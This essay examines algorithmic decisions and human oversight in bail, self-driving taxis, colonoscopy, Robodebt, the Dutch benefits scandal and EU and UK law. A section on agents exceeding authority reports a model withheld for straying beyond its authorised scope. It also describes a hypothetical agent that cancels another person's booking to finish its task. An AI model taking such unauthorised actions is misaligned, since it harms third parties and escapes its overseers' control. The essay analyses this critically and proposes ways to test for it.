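Some disagreements between a judge and an algorithm reflect different aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing offenders. The judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

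Stevenson and Doleac reported in an earlier version of their paper (2019) that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. This need not be a mistake, because a judge may think a 19-year-old is less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. A researcher who measured only reoffending would count the leniency as an error.

In bail decisions, judges have less room for such aims, so what defendants do next is a fairer test of judges' overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

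Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges did well because they were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. They seem to have recognised some real exceptions, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, while most of their colleagues saw exceptions where there were none.

A court could use this finding by recording each judge's overrides and giving more discretion to those who improve on the algorithm. It would need many cases for each judge, since someone who makes only 20 overrides may do well by luck. When a judge jailed someone the algorithm would have released, the court also could not observe how that person would have behaved if released.

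A recommendation can also influence a judge without telling her anything new about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who followed the recommendation has some protection from criticism if a released defendant commits a crime.

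Elections may affect how often judges follow an algorithm's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The fact that judges often follow an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that they find its advice useful.

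### Cars without drivers

A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, but no human decides whether to brake or change lanes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove with no one behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. The peer-reviewed study appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

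Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The crash rate for human drivers came from official crash records, adjusted for injuries that people do not report to the police.

The researchers worked for Waymo, so the company had an interest in the result. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated cars, so outsiders can check the count. The human crash rate is harder to establish, because it depends on how unreported crashes are adjusted for and how closely the roads people drive on match those the taxis use. The baseline also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would compare better with the taxis than the average driver does.

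The mileage was also too small to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, one would expect about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles of human driving, with a roughly even chance of none.

Even so, Waymo's crash record is much stronger evidence for replacing humans than the bail trials provide. Injury crashes can be observed whether a human or the software was driving, whereas no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. People also largely agree that fewer injuries are better. The evidence applies only to the cities and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform in a snowstorm in another city.

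### Doctors who work without AI again

A person can take over from an algorithm only if she can still do the work. In colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can point out possible ones on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where randomised trials give the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians detect disease.

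*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

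Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it. But no comparison group went through the same months without AI, so something else may have changed. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved before AI was introduced. This could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, although less attentive doctors might also do worse with AI.

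The doctors were experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. They may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the software to point something out, which would probably be easier to reverse. A trial could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, then regularly testing both groups without it. Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital that expects its doctors to catch the software's errors has reason to keep measuring how well they do alone.

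### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme later known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their income. Payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The software divided each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

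Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the second half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. The software spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights. The resulting average of A$1,000 is correct, but it does not show what she earned while receiving benefits, so she wrongly appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed.

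Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, often by asking employers for records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If they could not, or did not answer, the government could demand the money on the basis of the average. Officials had designed this process even though a department's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages this way would be unlawful without new legislation. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes set out this history in 2023.

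The government was slow to correct the errors, partly because it dealt with each complaint separately. Tribunal members ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt, but these rulings were unpublished and did not bind the government in other cases. By not appealing, the government avoided a public ruling that might have ended the scheme. Because the same rule had produced the debts, each lost case was evidence that thousands of others were wrong too. The government did not concede in the Federal Court until November 2019. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

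### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to select childcare-benefit claims for closer checks. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the algorithm learned from past cases and gave each claim a risk score, which not having Dutch nationality could raise. An official reviewed the high-scoring claims and made the final decision, but received no explanation of the scores, and so could not tell whether a claim scored high because of a missing document or because of the parent's nationality.

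The algorithm influenced which parents the authority investigated, but officials and courts decided what happened to them. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs herself, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A mother who owed a nursery €300 might have to repay €12,000. Officials also labelled many parents as fraudsters on weak grounds and refused them affordable repayment plans. With a more accurate risk score, the authority would have investigated fewer innocent parents, but these penalties would still have been unfair.

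Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Many parents could not see their full files, so they did not know what they had to disprove. In 2017 one of the authority's legal advisers warned that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on the advice. A parliamentary committee published its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

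In both countries, people harmed by the system could complain to a person. But most of the people who handled individual cases could not change the rule, and those who could had political and financial reasons to keep it. In that situation, adding a human reviewer to each case does little. An agency could do more by publishing the share of its decisions overturned on appeal and suspending the rule when that share passes a limit set in advance.

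### An agent that exceeds its authority

Robodebt's software did what officials had set it up to do, and the fault lay in their instructions. An AI agent can also do things that nobody authorised. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

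An agent is competent if it can complete a task well. To be a reliable delegate, it must also stay within the permission it was given for the task. Suppose a court asks an agent to find a supervision place for a defendant, and every programme is full. A competent but unreliable agent might log in to a programme's computer, cancel someone else's place and book it for the defendant. A test that checked only whether the defendant had a place would count this as a success.

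Greater competence can make this problem worse, because only an agent that can operate the programme's computer can cancel someone's place. Even if an agent exceeded its authority in only one case out of 200, a court that used it for 10,000 cases a year could expect about 50 unauthorised actions, and a judge who saw only the final orders might not notice any of them.

The news report does not establish how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped or how much harm it could have done, so it is no basis for comparing the model with human employees, who also sometimes exceed their authority. OpenAI's choice does show that a developer can consider a model too unreliable to release because of faults that a test of its answers would miss. A court could test an agent for the same fault by giving it tasks it can complete only by breaking a rule, and recording how often it stops and reports that it cannot finish.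 The court could also let the agent read the list of supervision places but not change it.

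## Laws that reserve decisions for humans

An institution may break the law by letting an algorithm make a decision, even with good evidence that the algorithm decides well. European data-protection law restricts decisions made without a human, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of many systems, and Britain and California have their own rules. Most of these laws are based on the assumption that a person in charge of a system will notice its mistakes.

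### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union identified three conditions for the right to apply: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

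An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she must at least be able to have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

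The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a bank can break it even if no applicant complains. But an applicant can consent to an automated decision, which suggests that the law mainly protects her interests rather than a relationship among citizens.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. Under European regulators' guidelines, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

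### When a score is the decision

The Court's 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

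The Court held that when a score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

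The Court judged whether the score was a decision by its effect on the applicant. That suits a law meant to protect her, because she loses the loan whatever anyone intended. But this notion of a decision differs from both the mental and the institutional ones. Nobody at SCHUFA formed an intention about OQ's loan, and the score meets only the part of Bergstra's definition that requires a usable record. The ruling does not show that the program decided anything in the sense that matters for blame.

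Under this test, whether a score is a decision depends on what its users do with it. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another reads each applicant's file and refuses 60. The same score would probably be a decision at the first bank but might not be at the second. The Court set no percentage as a threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores.

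Frequent agreement with a score is also imperfect evidence of reliance on it. If the first bank's staff would have refused 95 of the 100 applicants without seeing their scores, the scores added only two refusals. A regulator could measure reliance by giving staff the same files with and without the score.

### A right to an explanation

In 2025 the Court of Justice considered what an organisation must tell someone about an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as inadequate in an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

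The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because she could not contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. An expert advising the Vienna court had wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be more suitable.

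Suppose a firm gives every applicant 30 points, adds 4 for each year at the same address and 10 for each contract paid off, and subtracts 10 for living in certain neighbourhoods. An applicant needs 50 points. A woman who has lived at the same address in one of those neighbourhoods for a year and paid off two contracts scores 30 + 4 + 20 − 10 = 44. The firm can truthfully tell her that one more paid contract would have raised her score to 54.

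That advice is useful, but she would also have scored 54 without the deduction for her neighbourhood, and she may have better reason to contest that deduction. A firm that chooses which alternative to mention can leave out the most troubling one. The ruling offers some protection because it requires the explanation to let her understand which of her personal data the firm used.

A firm also can't refuse to give an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. The Court ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when it would compromise a trade secret.

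The Court required an account of the principles "actually applied", which is what Cox calls an aligned explanation, one that matches how the decision-maker reached the result. If she is right that even honest judges often fail to give one, the law requires a more candid explanation for a decision about a phone contract than courts usually give for their own rulings.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

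Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy association IAPP, adds that two people must verify a biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it. For most other systems, Article 14 does not require a human to decide each case.

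These duties do not apply yet. For the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

| Systems | Start of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
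| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists August 2030 as the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities. A benefits agency could therefore run an older program for almost four more years before Article 14 applied to it.

### Britain and California

Britain has loosened the rule it inherited from the EU. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in Britain. The new articles, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, generally permit significant automated decisions if people are told about them and can comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

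California adopted a law in September 2026 against letting AI alone decide to fire a worker. Any such rule raises the question of how much a human must do. For example, a manager who takes ten minutes to review and sign a program's list of 20 recommended dismissals has spent an average of 30 seconds on each worker.

Her signature doesn't seem to count as "meaningful" under British law, but a regulator would still need evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they change the result. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) argues that many discrimination risks are similar in fully and partly automated decisions. People may follow a computer because it seems infallible, or because doing so reduces their own responsibility.

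### The control problem

Reviewers tend to become complacent about a reliable system, which the philosopher John Zerilli and others call the control problem. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She pointed out that engineers automate a task because a computer does it better, and then ask a person to check the computer.

Such a person may be unable to follow the computer because it works too fast or uses too much information. Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person could not watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. The person's skills may also fade from lack of use. Zerilli and others are mainly concerned that as a system gets better, the person starts to assume it is right and stops looking for errors.

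In studies of aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Complacency affects experts as much as novices, and training does little to prevent it. Making reviewers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, is therefore unlikely to be enough. But most of this research concerns people who monitor a continuous process. The half-hour limit may not apply to an official who reads one file at a time, although she can still come to trust the system too much.

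Zerilli and others conclude that a system generally should not make high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than humans at them. They recommend dividing a task so that highly reliable software handles some parts and people handle the rest without having to check the software. They also think tools with obvious weaknesses, such as some risk scores, can be used cautiously, because people keep thinking for themselves when using them.

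### Testing the conclusion

The control problem implies that a better system can sometimes produce worse results. The following invented figures show how:

| System's errors per 100 cases | Share the reviewer catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 6 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 |
| 4 | 5% | 3.8 |

The second system makes half as many errors as the first, but more go uncorrected because the reviewer misses 80 percent of them instead of 30. When a system's errors halve, more errors go uncorrected only if the share the reviewer misses more than doubles. If she had caught only half of the first system's errors, 10 would have remained, and the second system would have been the better choice. The figures leave out correct rulings that she overturns, which may be more common when she distrusts the system.

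Officials working without the system may make more errors than it does. If they get 15 cases in 100 wrong and the system gets 10 wrong, the system is an improvement even if its reviewer never catches an error. Judged by average accuracy alone, a system has to be better than people, but not by much.

A larger margin may be justified because an agency can't be sure how accurate its system is. If the system gets 90 percent of 200 test cases right, its true accuracy is probably between about 86 and 94 percent, and 86 percent is barely better than the officials' 85 percent. If its accuracy is near the low end, an update or a new group of claimants could make it less accurate than the officials, and a complacent reviewer might not notice.

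An agency can reduce this uncertainty by testing the system on more cases and checking it regularly. It can also run catch trials, in which it mixes rulings it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's work and records how many she corrects. Until it has run these trials, the agency should judge the system as if the reviewer would correct none of its errors.

The standard is useful only where people agree on what counts as an error, so it cannot settle the ratio of D to F in a bail case.

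### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the checks these rules call for, so the rules can legitimise flawed systems. For example, an agency that wouldn't dare let an unreliable program stop people's benefits by itself might adopt it if an official signs every letter. The agency and the program's seller can then blame the official for the program's mistakes.

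Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's plan before it was allowed to go ahead.

His argument is strongest when a system is accepted because a human is supposed to review its decisions. If an agency would have used the system anyway, even a weak reviewer may prevent some harm, though she may also add errors. His objection applies less to the AI Act than to a law that requires only a human signature, because the Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve suitable accuracy.

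People can also trust other safeguards too much. One algorithmic system in Washington, D.C. was in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, because people had long assumed someone had tested it rigorously. Green's demand for evidence in advance would apply to that assumption too.

### Three forms of review

An agency can have a human review every case, review only the cases people appeal, or audit the whole system. Suppose a program handles 10,000 benefit claims a year and wrongly refuses 300.

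Reviewing every case is meant to stop wrong decisions before they take effect. At five minutes a claim, this would take about 833 hours. If the officials catch a tenth of the wrongful refusals, 30 people benefit. This form of review makes most sense when a mistake would do immediate harm that is hard to undo, and when reviewers have enough time to examine the evidence themselves.

An appeal lets a claimant correct the facts and have someone listen to her. The human intervention that Article 22 guarantees can work as an appeal, and the right to an explanation helps people decide whether to ask for it. If 60 of the 300 appeal and four-fifths of them succeed, 48 people benefit. They may supply information that neither the program nor a reviewer could have used because it was never in the file. But the 240 who do not appeal get nothing, and they may include the people least able to deal with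 officials.

An audit can reveal errors that many cases share. If officials spend an hour on each of 500 randomly chosen claims, they should find about 15 wrongful refusals. If 9 of these come from the same mistake in calculating income, that mistake probably caused about 180 of the 300 wrongful refusals. The agency can then correct the rule and reopen the earlier cases. Robodebt's victims needed this kind of remedy, since winning an individual appeal left the rule in place for everyone else.

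An audit can also find discrimination that is invisible in a single case. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a customer refused a loan on a bank's website cannot see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. He also describes a British medical school that selected students in the 1980s using a program that had learned from the staff's earlier choices. The program discriminated against women and people with immigrant backgrounds. If the same staff had reviewed the program's choices one by one, they might well have agreed.

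But an audit doesn't give individuals a hearing, and it may come too late for someone who has already lost her home. A law therefore has to match the form of review to the harm it is meant to prevent. Zuiderveen Borgesius favours separate rules for different sectors over a single general rule, and the differences between these forms of review support his view. A face match that could lead to an arrest needs to be checked before the police act on it, while someone refused a phone contract can usually wait for an appeal.
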